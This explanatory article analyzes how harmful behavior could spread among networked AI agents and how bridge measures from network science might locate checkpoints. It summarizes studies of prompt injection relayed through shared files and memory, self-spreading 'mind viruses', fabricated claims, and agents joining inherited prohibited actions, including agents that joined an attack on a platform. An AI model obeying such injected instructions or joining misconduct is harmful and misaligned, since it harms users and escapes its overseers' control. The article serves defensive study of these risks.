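# Bridge points in networks of AI agents: how harmful behavior could spread and where to stop it

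## What does it mean for harmful behavior to spread among AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, a memory or messages to others. Companies and private users now run many agents at once, and those agents pass one another text, files and tasks. Harmful behavior can spread through these exchanges. Researchers study this using ideas from network science, which maps who can reach whom, and from the study of diffusion, which tracks how diseases, rumors and habits pass from person to person. Researchers in both fields pay close attention to bridges, which connect groups that otherwise have little contact. In a network of agents, a bridge can be an agent, a channel between two agents, or a shared store, such as a file, memory, repository or website that several agents read and write.

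Suppose a company runs one agent that sorts incoming email and another that releases software. The two never exchange messages, and outsiders can't contact the release agent directly. An outsider sends an email with instructions buried in it, and the email agent copies them into a project's shared file while updating the project's notes. Later the release agent opens the file to see what needs doing and carries out the instructions, using permissions the email agent never had.

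The company is invented, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reproduced the central step in simulation. Content from a poisoned document got into one assistant's memory, then into a document that assistant wrote later, and then into the memory of a second assistant working for someone else.

### How agents reach one another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), defines a link between agents as any channel through which one agent affects another. This includes structured software calls, messages in plain language and shared folders.

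Delegation is the most structured kind of link between agents. For example, a coding agent starts several worker agents and gives each a sub-task, or a customer-service agent routes a query to a specialist agent. Direct messages are less structured, since either agent may write first. Agents can also use a shared store, where one leaves text that another finds, without addressing it to anyone. Public platforms link agents too, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Many systems combine these links. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a human user, post in a forum, message each other privately and trade in a marketplace.

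Reid and colleagues asked companies how they used agents in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. Agents working for different people in the same organization interacted mainly through documents, calendars and codebases. A diagram of only the designed connections would therefore leave out many of the actual ones.

Researchers draw the system as a graph. *MESA* (2026), which ranks communication channels by how much they matter for security, defines the graph as *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of agents (nodes) and *E* is the set of channels (arrows). An arrow from *u* to *v* means that *u* can send to *v*, but not necessarily that *v* can send to *u*. *Share-Borne AI Virus* adds files as nodes, with an arrow from a file to each agent that reads it and from an agent to each file it writes. The order of events also matters. If the release agent read the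 project file in the morning and the email assistant wrote to it in the afternoon, nothing the assistant wrote there has reached the release agent yet.

An agent's degree is the number of direct connections it has. If the connections have directions, one can count incoming and outgoing connections separately. A hub is an agent with far more connections than most. A path is a sequence of channels from one agent to another, and a hop is a single step in which a behavior passes from one agent to the next. A community is a group of agents with many connections to each other and few to agents outside the group, such as the agents that work on one codebase.

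An experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these terms. Six coding agents worked on a shared project, and one was given an ideology to spread. In one layout, that agent could message all five others, so it had five outgoing connections and could reach any of them in one hop. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the remaining four. Every path to those four took at least two hops and ran through the same intermediary. Removing the link to the intermediary would cut off the infected agent, so that link is a bridge even in the strict graph-theory sense of a link whose removal disconnects the network. Bridges in real networks are rarely this clear, and finding them takes formal measures.

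Hop counts may not be comparable across studies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counts the planted document's infection of the first assistant as hop 1, so its longest chains, at eight hops, include seven transmissions from one assistant to another.

### Four things that can spread

"Spread" covers several processes, and a measurement of one provides little information about another. Agents may spread a set of instructions, a false statement, a belief or convention, or a course of misconduct.

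**Copied instructions.** Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to keep the two apart "instruction boundary collapse". Prompt injection exploits this failure by placing malicious instructions in a model's input. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in something the agent fetches, such as a web page or an email. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that a well-meaning user can then trigger the attack just by asking for a summary. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Memory poisoning plants content in an agent's long-term memory, where it can influence work unrelated to the document it came from. One attack can combine all three.

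*Share-Borne AI Virus* uses two standards to decide whether an assistant has adopted harmful behavior. An assistant is goal-infected if its memory keeps the attacker's goal, and fully infected if it also keeps enough of the copying instructions to pass the attack on. A language model acting as judge applied both standards to every memory snapshot. Among assistants built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% were goal-infected but only 71% were fully infected, because many kept the goal but reworded the part about passing it on. The lower figure matters more for studying bridges, since an agent that adopts a goal but never transmits it doesn't spread the attack. Microsoft Research judged adoption by behavior, using a message that told each recipient to hand over its user's private wallet data and forward the request. All six agents in the test group did both.

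**False or poisoned content.** A false claim can spread without any instruction to copy it. On the same Microsoft platform, the testers got one agent to post a fabricated accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents made up corroborating details. The comments measure exposure and interest, but they don't show that all 42 agents believed the accusation. A single agent wrote 108 of them, and at least one participant objected to the whole thread.

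Decisions give a better measure. *MESA* compares a system's final answer with the known correct one. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listening agent chose between options, such as two routes, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The gap between a model's score and that of a listener that ignores the liar shows how much false content influenced the model's decisions.

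Harmful content can keep affecting agents after it is no longer visible. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compared the output of later agents in pairs of trials that were identical except that one started from toxic content and the other from neutral content. The toxic start measurably changed that output even where an automatic classifier had judged the stored memories clean. Scanning what passes between agents will therefore undercount this kind of spread.

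**A shared convention or belief.** Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if the agents that adopt it act in ways that pass it on. Their examples range from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. In the coding team, a judge model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant it clearly advocated the ideology. The researchers had also tried questioning agents afterwards and judging the transcripts, but found both methods too noisy.

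For longer chains, the researchers separately measured whether an agent's files would prompt it to pass something on and whether the agent still held the original view when asked. In some chains, the infection rate stayed high even as the original ideology disappeared, so the agents were spreading something other than what the researchers had put in. One payload began as a case for American dominance and after several hops had turned into a protocol about the importance of x86 and Linux infrastructure.

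A belief can also persist in a group simply because many members hold it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports populations of agents that hold acceptable positions when questioned alone but the opposite positions in a group. Questioning the same agents in both settings tests for this effect. Not every convention that spreads is harmful. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

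Agreement alone is weak evidence of spread, though. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. They ran on the same model and had started at the same time in the same situation, which is enough to explain the match. An experiment on spread therefore needs a comparison group of agents that had no contact with the source of the behavior.

**Misaligned conduct that other agents join.** An agent can take up a forbidden course of action that another agent has already begun, without obeying a planted command or accepting a false fact. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) suspect that agents that almost never start such conduct may readily join it. They built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take prohibited actions, and counted only actions that a protected log recorded the agent carrying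 out. On normal tasks, harm occurred in 0–5% of trials across four model configurations. When the agent inherited half-finished misconduct and an instruction to continue it, harm occurred in 40–95% of trials, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers simply asked for the same harmful act.

The jump is large, but it measures susceptibility to a single exposure. Wu and colleagues wrote the misconduct into the agent's own history, which probably influences it more than a message from a stranger would, and they did not test whether the agent would draw in others. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) looks for a more gradual effect by assessing agents' traits before and after games in which cooperation conflicts with self-interest. It finds that agents with default instructions drift toward anti-social behavior. METR (2026), an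 organization that evaluates AI models, reported a case outside the laboratory in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found a shared message board, and 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### The bridge hypothesis

Harmful behavior spreads between groups of agents mostly through a few positions in the network, and a defender can identify those positions before an attack.

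The idea that defenders can find bridge points in advance could be wrong in two ways. Harmful behavior might spread between groups through dozens of minor contacts, none of which matters much, or through a few positions that nobody could have identified beforehand. In a fair test, the defender would name the positions first, then release something harmless but traceable in one group and record how it reaches the others.

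*Share-Borne AI Virus* offers some early evidence that spread can be very uneven. In twelve simulations with 30 assistants each, 53% of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, and a defender could have counted their readers beforehand. In one run, a single document led to 22 of the 30 infections, 14 of them directly, so the position that matters may be a file rather than an assistant. But these figures combine transmissions within groups and between them. A widely read assistant is a hub, and a hub may have no ties outside its own community.

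Even if the hypothesis is true, it helps a defender only under certain conditions, and one is that the defender knows the network. Wu and colleagues examined how public software for testing agents separates one test from the next. In one popular tool, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data under the default settings, although no one had set up a channel between them. Another tool gave each environment its own network, and the same attempt failed. Channels can also form during an attack. In Microsoft's wallet experiment, every agent chose the next recipient from a directory.

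The behavior also has to survive the crossing, or there is nothing at the bridge to stop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates the probability *p* that a chain of infections continues for one more hop. If *p* stays constant, the share of chains that reach hop *h* is

*S*(*h*) = *S*(1) × *p*^(*h* − 1),

where *S*(1) is the share that infect at least one assistant. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna *p* was 0.71, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was 0.98. Over five further hops about 18% of Luna's chains would survive, against 90% of DeepSeek's. These are averages over all hops between assistants that run the same model. A hop between communities may well be harder, since the agents on the far side can have other models, tasks and instructions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues forced their ideologies through a single go-between, few got past it; then again, they had bred those ideologies in the layout where everyone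 was one hop away. A behavior can also cross in altered form, as the American-dominance payload did, and a filter that looks for the original wording would let it through.

Finally, acting at the bridge has to be less of a burden than acting everywhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to their mind viruses. An organization that controls all its agents can add such a warning to every one of them with little effort, so it gains little against that threat by looking for bridges. Bridges are more useful when a measure takes human time or interrupts legitimate work. A classifier tested in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught all the infected memories produced by the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones, an error rate that would be tolerable at a few checkpoints but a nuisance at thousands. Bridges are also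 more useful when the agents belong to different organizations. As Reid and colleagues note, contracts or platform rules may govern a link between two companies, while a link to an agent on the open web may have no rules at all. A company can't put a warning into everyone else's agents, but it can still decide what to let through between those agents and its own.

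## How is a bridge in a network identified?

Researchers have several ways to find bridges in a network, and the results don't always agree. A network of nine agents can illustrate why. A1, A2, A3 and A4 can all message one another, and so can B1, B2, B3 and B4. The ninth agent, X, has two-way channels to A1 and B1 only. Anything that spreads from the A agents to the B agents has to go from A1 to X to B1.

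Anything that gets across must pass through A1, X and B1. X looks like the obvious bridge, but A1 and B1 each have four connections, while X has two. Some measures rank X above A1 and others rank A1 above X, because researchers designed them to capture different things.

### Strict bridges and articulation points

The simplest test is to remove a link or an agent and check whether this cuts some of the remaining agents off from others. A link whose removal does so is a strict bridge, and an agent whose removal does so is an articulation point. The nine-agent network has two strict bridges, A1–X and X–B1, and the agents A1, X and B1 are articulation points.

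A network can have an articulation point without having any strict bridges. Suppose X could message all eight other agents, as a coordinator of two teams might. X would still be the only connection between the teams, but cutting any single link would not isolate any agent. A defender who checked only for strict bridges would miss X.

Both tests give only a yes or a no, so they don't separate important cases from trivial ones. If an agent has only one channel, that channel is a strict bridge, even though cutting it isolates only that agent. *Bridges in Complex Networks* (2016) instead scores each link by the number of nodes its removal cuts off from the largest connected part of the network. A1–X scores 4, because removing it separates the four A agents from the other five. The same paper reports that randomly rewiring real networks, while keeping each node's number of connections the same,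 hardly changed the share of links that were strict bridges. That share seems to depend mostly on how many connections each node has, so it is a poor guide to whether a network contains separate communities.

One extra link can also eliminate every strict bridge and articulation point. A direct channel between A2 and B2 would do this in the nine-agent network, while leaving its two groups as recognizable as before. *Localized Bridging Centrality for Distributed Network Analysis* (Nanda and Kotz, 2008) reports that articulation points were rare in the wireless networks studied, except where links were sparse.

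### Local bridges and weak ties

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter dealt with this problem by loosening the definition. He expected that in a large social network, a tie would rarely be the only path between two people, so he called a tie a local bridge if, without it, the two people would be more than two steps apart. The length of the shortest detour is the local bridge's "degree", which is unrelated to an agent's degree. Once A2 and B2 have their own channel, A1–X is a local bridge of degree 4, because the shortest detour is A1–A2–B2–B1–X. A strict bridge has infinite degree. The longer the detour, the more the tie matters, and a long detour may be useless if messages get distorted at every step.

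Granovetter is better known for arguing that bridges are weak ties. He measured the strength of a tie by the time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual favors that go into it. Suppose Ann is close to both Bob and Carol. Bob and Carol will probably meet through her and, since both resemble her, get along. Granovetter simplified this by assuming that they always have at least a weak tie. Ann can then also reach Bob through Carol, so her strong tie to Bob can't be a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong ties, which is unusual. As evidence, Granovetter cited an analysis of 651 maps of social ties. In 90% of them, two close contacts of the same person lacked a tie to each other less often than chance would predict.

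This reasoning depends on how people make friends, and it may fail for AI agents. Two people with a close friend in common often meet, but two worker agents with the same coordinator have no channel between them unless the developer creates one, however often each receives messages from the coordinator. An agent network's bridges can therefore also be its busiest channels, and a defender who searched only the rarely used channels would miss them.

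Granovetter's paper also gives no way to score a whole network. In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, Watts calls it "almost entirely qualitative in nature". It contains no formulas, which came from other researchers.

### Structural holes, effective size and constraint

Ronald Burt, also a sociologist, focused on the gap a tie spans rather than the tie itself. His 1992 book describes a structural hole as a separation between contacts that aren't redundant. Two contacts are redundant to the extent that they have a strong relationship with each other. X spans a structural hole because its two contacts have no link between them. A2 doesn't span any because its three contacts can all message one another.

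Effective size is the number of contacts an agent has after a deduction for redundancy. For networks in which a link either exists or doesn't, the software manual page *measure_holes function* gives the formula

effective size = *n* − 2*t*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of contacts and *t* is the number of links among them. X has two contacts and no links between them, so its effective size is 2. A1 has four contacts with three links among them, which gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. A2 has three contacts with three links among them, which gives 3 − 6/3 = 1. For the purpose of hearing something new, A2 might as well have one contact.

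Constraint is Burt's measure of how little room an agent has to act as a broker. It is high when an agent has few contacts, or when its contacts have close ties to each other. In its usual form, for an agent *i*,

constraint(*i*) = Σ ( *p*(*i*, *j*) + Σ *p*(*i*, *q*) × *p*(*q*, *j*) )².

The outer sum runs over *i*'s contacts *j*, and the inner sum runs over *i*'s other contacts *q*. The term *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of *i*'s dealings that involve *j*. Without data on traffic, each of an agent's contacts gets an equal share.

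Each of X's contacts has a share of 1/2, and there are no indirect ties to add, so X's constraint is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.50. Each of A1's contacts has a share of 1/4, but A2 is also tied to A1 indirectly through A3 and A4, and A2 accounts for a third of the ties of each. A2's total share is therefore 1/4 + 2 × (1/4 × 1/3) = 5/12. A3 and A4 have the same total, while X has only its direct 1/4. A1's constraint is 3 × (5/12)² + (1/4)² = 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.87 for A2.

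Constraint is a doubtful way to find structural holes in large networks. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* (Johnson and Sasson, 2026) breaks the formula into parts, the first of which is one divided by the number of contacts (when all ties are equal). That part accounts for all of X's 0.50 but only 0.25 of A1's 0.58. On number of contacts alone, A1 would look like the better broker, but redundancy among its contacts raises its constraint above X's. When Johnson and Sasson simulated more than 84,000 networks of 5 to 400 nodes, however, redundancy rarely made much difference. Constraint varied from node to node mostly because of how many contacts each node had and how evenly it divided its ties among them. A defender who picked out the least constrained agents in a large network would probably get a list of hubs.

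### Betweenness

Effective size and constraint also depend only on an agent's immediate surroundings. X would have the same scores if A1 and B1 had no other contacts and X connected just two agents instead of two groups.

Betweenness takes in the whole network. Linton Freeman published the measure in 1977, and Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, explained it again alongside its rivals. The formula is

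betweenness(*v*) = Σ *g*(*s*, *t*; *v*) / *g*(*s*, *t*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of other agents *s* and *t*, *g*(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths between them, and *g*(*s*, *t*; *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. If a pair has two equally short paths and *v* is on one of them, *v* gets half a point.

X is on the only shortest path between each of the four A agents and each of the four B agents, so its betweenness is 4 × 4 = 16. A1 lies between its three teammates and the five agents beyond it (X and the B group), so its betweenness is 3 × 5 = 15. A2 scores 0 because no shortest path between two other agents passes through it. Freeman showed that the highest possible score in a network of *n* agents is (*n*² − 3*n* + 2)/2, which only the center of a star can reach. For nine agents the maximum is 28, so X has 57% of it and A1 has 54%. Burt (2015) describes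 betweenness as a count of the structural holes to which a person has exclusive access.

Counting paths by hand is easy for nine agents, but the standard methods used to take time proportional to *n*³, where *n* is the number of agents. *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality* (Brandes, 2001) reduced this to roughly *n* × *m*, where *m* is the number of links. For 10,000 agents and 100,000 links, that is about a billion steps instead of a trillion.

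Brandes' algorithm starts from each agent in turn and finds the shortest paths to all the others. It then works backward from the most distant agents, giving each agent on a path one point for every agent that lies behind it. Starting from A2, the most distant agents are B2, B3 and B4. All three lie behind B1, so B1 gets 3 points. X gets 4, for B1 and the three agents behind it, and A1 gets 5. Where there are several shortest paths, the algorithm divides the points among them. Once the algorithm has started from all nine agents, X has 32 points. This total counts each pair of agents twice, once from each end, so it is halved to 16.

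On a computer of the time, the algorithm took 448 seconds to process a network of 4,259 drug users with 61,693 links. The largest part of that network analyzed before then contained 494 people and took 25 minutes. If the links have different lengths, the time rises to the order of *nm* + *n*² log *n*. Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from applying betweenness to one company's agents. The same approach can score channels instead of agents, which helps in deciding which channels to protect.

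### Bridging centrality

Scores of 16 and 15 hardly distinguish the go-between from the group member next to it. Woochang Hwang and colleagues introduced bridging centrality in 2006 to separate nodes that lie between communities from nodes that are central within one. They multiplied betweenness by a bridging coefficient:

bridging coefficient(*v*) = (1/*d*(*v*)) / Σ (1/*d*(*i*)),

where *d*(*v*) is the degree of *v* and the sum runs over its neighbors *i*. The coefficient is high for a node that has few connections of its own but whose neighbors have many. X has two connections and its neighbors have four each, so its coefficient is (1/2) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. A1 has four connections, three neighbors with three connections each and one neighbor with two. Its coefficient is (1/4) / (3 × 1/3 + 1/2) = 1/6. Multiplying by betweenness gives 16 for X and 2.5 for A1.

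The coefficient is of little use alone. A2's is 4/11, more than twice A1's, although A2 doesn't connect any other agents to each other. A2's bridging centrality is 0 because its betweenness is 0.

The gap can be even larger when a network has a hub. In an example from Hwang's group, reprinted by Nanda and Kotz, a hub with four connections has the highest betweenness in the network, 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a node with two connections on the route between groups has 0.53. Their bridging coefficients are 0.10 and 0.86, so the hub has a bridging centrality of 0.07 and the other node has 0.46. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2008) report in *Bridging centrality* that deleting high-scoring nodes from various networks disrupted them badly but left most of their structure intact. This is consistent with the nodes lying between groups instead of holding a group together.

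But dividing by degree can give a low score to a bridge with many connections. In the earlier version of the network where X coordinates both teams and can message all eight agents, its betweenness is still 16 because every path between the teams runs through it. But its bridging coefficient falls from 1 to 1/16, and its bridging centrality from 16 to 1. In a larger network, this coordinator could rank below many minor go-betweens even though it is the only connection between its two teams. Coordinators with many connections are common in agent systems, so searches for bridges among agents should also check articulation points and betweenness.

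Bridging centrality also has no natural cutoff. *Bridging centrality*, a 2007 patent application by Zhang, Ramanathan and colleagues from Hwang's group, counts the top 25% of nodes as bridging nodes, on the grounds that lower scores are of little interest. The genetics paper *Exploring Wound-Healing Genomic Machinery with a Network-Based Approach* uses the top 10%. Either rule can pick out "bridges" in a network that has no separate communities.

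### Why the rankings differ

B1 has the same scores as A1, and the remaining B agents have the same scores as A2.

| Measure | X | A1 | A2 | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 4 | 3 | Many direct connections |
| Effective size | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | Many contacts that don't duplicate one another |
| Constraint | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.87 | Few contacts, or contacts with close ties to each other (brokers score low) |
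| Betweenness | 16 | 15 | 0 | On the shortest paths between many pairs |
| Bridging coefficient | 1 | 0.17 | 0.36 | Few connections, but to agents with many |
| Bridging centrality | 16 | 2.5 | 0 | On many shortest paths and between well-connected agents |

A1 scores higher than X on effective size because it hears from both X and its own group. The three other members of the group count as only 1.5 contacts, but X has just one contact on that side. X scores slightly better on constraint because three of A1's four ties go to agents that are all connected to each other.

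The betweenness ranking depends on the sizes of the groups. If the A group had ten members and the B group still had four, X would lie between 10 × 4 = 40 pairs and A1 between 9 × 5 = 45, so A1 would overtake X even though the groups were connected in the same way. X would still have a much higher bridging centrality than A1.

Effective size suits a defender who wants to know which agent takes in material from the most separate sources. Betweenness is better for estimating how many pairs of agents would lose their most direct route if one agent went offline. Bridging centrality helps a defender find a checkpoint that handles traffic between groups and little else. Inspecting everything at X would not disrupt either team's daily work, whereas inspecting everything at A1 would also slow A1's conversations with its teammates.

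### Where agent networks break the assumptions

All of these scores come from a drawing of the network, and the drawing leaves things out.

**Shortest paths.** Freeman assumed that a message takes a shortest path and that the sender has no preference among equally short ones. An agent carrying copied instructions may send them to all its contacts, so some copies would take longer routes. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* summarizes Borgatti's argument that a node matters because of how often traffic flows through it and how long traffic takes to reach it. Both depend on how the traffic moves. Some versions of bridging centrality therefore drop shortest paths. Zhang and colleagues treat each link as an electrical resistor and measure the current through each node, which gives longer routes some weight. The wound-healing paper uses random walks. Neither method models a self-copying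 message exactly, but either may come closer than shortest paths do.

**Two-way links.** Granovetter and Freeman both worked with symmetrical ties, but a channel between agents may run in only one direction. If X reads reports from A1 and B1 but can't send anything to either, nothing can cross from one group to the other through X. Brandes' algorithm needs only small changes to account for link direction, and it would then give X a betweenness of 0. *Identification of critical connectors in the directed reaction-centric graphs of microbial metabolic networks* similarly sets the bridging coefficient to 0 for any node that lacks either incoming or outgoing links. Constraint, however, adds up the traffic in both directions, as the formula in Centrality Zoo's *Burt's constraint* shows, so X would still score 0.50 and look like a broker.

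Betweenness gives every pair of agents the same weight, whether they exchange a thousand messages a day or none. Real traffic can be very uneven. In the Microsoft thread about a fabricated accusation, one agent out of 42 wrote more than a third of the comments. Constraint accounts for this through the shares *p*(*i*, *j*). For betweenness, one can give each link a length, and Brandes' algorithm then finds the paths with the smallest total length. A busy channel needs a short length, such as 1 divided by its number of messages, because using the message counts themselves would steer the shortest paths away from the busiest channels.

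**A complete and fixed map.** Suppose A2 and B2 have a direct channel that the defender doesn't know about. On the defender's map, X still has a betweenness of 16 and A2 has 0, but the true values are 3 and 9. They change because 11 of the 16 pairs that span the two groups now have a shorter route through A2 and B2, and another four have one that is as short as the route through X. Adding the channel to the map wouldn't entirely fix the problem for someone who relies on bridging centrality, which would still rank X first, at 3 against 1.9 for A2. Wu and colleagues found a hidden channel between two supposedly separate test environments, so this is a realistic worry.

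Maps also go out of date. *Betweenness Centrality* (Nasre, Pontecorvi and Ramachandran, 2013) shows how to update betweenness scores when a link appears or gets shorter, without recalculating from scratch. The method doesn't cover links that disappear, which would happen constantly in a system that starts and stops agents as needed. Even an up-to-date map doesn't show the order in which agents read and write, so it can contain paths that no message could have followed.

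If nobody has a map of the whole network, as is likely when agents belong to several companies, a local version of bridging centrality may still work. Nanda and Kotz replace betweenness in the whole network with betweenness among a node's direct neighbors. A1 scores 3 because it connects X to each of A1's three teammates, and X scores 1 because it connects a single pair. Multiplying by the bridging coefficient puts X ahead again, at 1 against 0.5. Nanda and Kotz got similar rankings from the local and full versions on the networks they tried. Someone still has to collect the scores to rank all the nodes, and a compromised agent might report a false one.

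### From a broker's advantage to a source of danger

Burt developed his theory to explain why some people do better than others. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he argues that brokers, people who connect separate groups, have a "vision advantage" because they see more of the available options and so are more likely to have good ideas. He tested this on several hundred managers at one company, and judges rated the brokers' ideas higher.

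It is reasonable to infer that an agent that hears from two separate groups is exposed to harmful material from both, and that it can pass material from one group to members of the other who would otherwise never meet it. The research on brokers' success doesn't test this, because it measures what the broker gains in pay, promotions or good ideas, while the harm here falls on the agents that the material reaches through the broker. A broker may even profit by passing nothing on. As Freeman noted, someone positioned between others can influence a group by withholding information as well as by distorting it.

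Granovetter thought risky and deviant behavior would need more early adopters than safe behavior before it could spread by itself. In one of his examples, workers at a textile plant fell ill after reporting bites from a mysterious insect. The first to show symptoms had almost no friends at the plant, and the illness spread faster once it reached workers who did. But isolated people can't pass much on, so Granovetter conjectured that people with many weak ties are best placed to spread such behavior, since some of their ties will be local bridges. He complained that diffusion studies almost never traced the exact path from person to person, which left little evidence to test the conjecture.

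The criticism of constraint further weakens the inference, because many of the studies that link structural holes to success rely on that measure. Johnson and Sasson argue that the results of these studies mostly reflect how many contacts people have, though they take no position on whether Burt's theory is true. If brokers do well mainly because they know many people, a defender can learn more about hubs than about bridges from these studies.

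Some gaps are also harder to cross than others. Burt points out that network models usually leave out what reinforces a structural hole, such as the stereotypes two groups hold about each other. X's scores would be the same whether the B agents accepted everything it sent or had instructions to distrust anything from outside their team. None of these measures can show whether a single message from X would be enough to change the B agents' behavior.

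## When is one bridge enough for a behavior to cross?

In the nine-agent network, whether a behavior spreads from the A agents through X to the B agents depends on how much exposure an agent needs before adopting it. In simple contagion, a single exposure can be enough, while in complex contagion an agent adopts a behavior only after several contacts reinforce it. For example, a person can catch a cold from one colleague but may join a strike only after several colleagues have.

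### Simple contagion

Suppose every message from an infected contact has the same chance β of converting the agent that reads it. The chance that the agent resists *n* messages in a row is (1 − β)^*n*, so the chance that it adopts the behavior is

1 − (1 − β)^*n*.

If β is 0.05, an agent has a 5% chance of adopting the behavior after one message and a 64% chance after 20. The behavior needs two hops to get from A1 to B1, through X. If A1 sends X 20 messages and X, once infected, sends 20 to B1, the chance that B1 adopts the behavior is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. With 100 messages per hop, it is 99%. A single go-between therefore delays simple contagion more than it prevents it, as long as the infected agents keep sending messages.

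The formula assumes that an agent that has resisted 19 messages is no harder to convert than one that has seen none. This may be wrong for language models. Suppose 5% of agents always accept a certain instruction and the other 95% never do. The first message still has a 5% chance of converting an agent, but the next 19 don't raise that chance, and the chance of getting through two agents stays at 0.25% however many messages they receive.

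Some evidence of this pattern comes from Moltbook, the social network for agents. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) analyzed three weeks of activity by 90,704 agents. In one of their models, each further exposure to a phrase was associated with a 47% lower rate of later adoption. They suggest that familiarity makes agents less responsive, but susceptible agents may instead adopt early, leaving the resistant ones to accumulate exposures. The data are weak evidence for either explanation because Yee and Koh looked for shared phrases of two to five words, and two agents can easily write the same short phrase without any contact.

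### The epidemic threshold

Infected agents may also recover, for example when someone wipes their memory. Let λ be the rate at which an infected agent infects each of its contacts, divided by the rate at which infected agents recover. The epidemic threshold is the value of λ above which an infection persists in the population and below which it dies out. For networks in which some agents have many more connections than others, the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the threshold as

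λ<sub>c</sub> = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩,

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees.

Squaring gives hubs heavy weight. If each of 1,000 agents has four connections, the threshold is 4/16 = 0.25. If instead 980 of them have three connections and 20 have 53, the mean is still four, but the mean square rises from 16 to 65, so the threshold falls to 0.06. An infection that would die out in the first network can persist in the second. In very large networks with extreme hubs, the mean square grows without limit and the threshold approaches zero.

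The formula relies on two strong assumptions, that all agents with the same degree are interchangeable and that an agent's degree has no bearing on the degrees of its contacts. In effect, it describes a network that rewires itself constantly while the infection spreads, so only the number of an agent's connections matters, not whom they lead to. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that the theory behind the formula is exact for such networks but can fail on fixed ones. If infected agents can recover and catch the infection again, the threshold on a fixed network falls to zero whenever the largest hub keeps growing with the network, even where the formula predicts a positive value.

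The larger problem for someone looking for bridges is that the formula doesn't account for them. The nine-agent network illustrates this, although it is far too small to have a meaningful threshold. Its mean degree is 28/9 and its mean squared degree is 10, so the formula gives 0.31. Replacing the channels A2–A3 and B2–B3 with A2–B2 and A3–B3 creates three routes between the groups instead of one, but the result is still 0.31 because every agent keeps the same number of connections.

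An alternative threshold in the same review uses the actual links. It is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the table of who is connected to whom. It doesn't help in this example, because it is 0.315 for both versions of the network. A threshold can help a defender judge whether an infection would persist in a population, but not where it would cross from one group to another.

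### Complex contagion and the width of a bridge

In simple contagion, extra contacts only add chances of infection. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied a rule under which extra contacts can also protect an agent, because it adopts a behavior only once at least a fraction φ of its contacts have. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single adopter can convert it, which for an agent with *k* contacts requires φ to be no more than 1/*k*. If φ is 0.18, agents with up to five contacts are vulnerable and those with six or more are not.

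A small seed can set off a large cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that runs through the network. Watts expresses this as

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) × ρ(*k*) × *p*(*k*) > *z*,

where *p*(*k*) is the share of agents with *k* contacts, ρ(*k*) is the probability that such an agent is vulnerable, and *z* is the mean number of contacts. Dividing both sides by *z* makes the condition easier to read: each new adopter must, on average, be able to convert more than one further agent without help.

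At first, adding connections helps the behavior spread because it links the vulnerable agents. Beyond some point, it hinders spread because most agents then have too many contacts for one adopter to sway them. Near that point, Watts found a single large cascade in 1,000 random trials, and it reached the whole network. A long record of minor incidents that did not spread would therefore be poor evidence that a network is safe.

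In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) responded to Granovetter's claim that "whatever is to be diffused" travels farther through weak ties. They think this holds for news and diseases but not for behavior that is costly, risky or controversial. People may hold back from such behavior until others have made it worthwhile, credible or legitimate, or until they are caught up in the mood of a crowd. Credibility is probably the easiest of these to imagine in an AI agent, which may treat a claim as more reliable when several other agents report it.

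Centola and Macy count the number of different sources rather than the number of messages. Hearing the same rumor ten times from one person is ten exposures but only one source. If adoption requires two sources, repetition over one channel isn't enough, so the width of a bridge (the number of ties it contains) is important.

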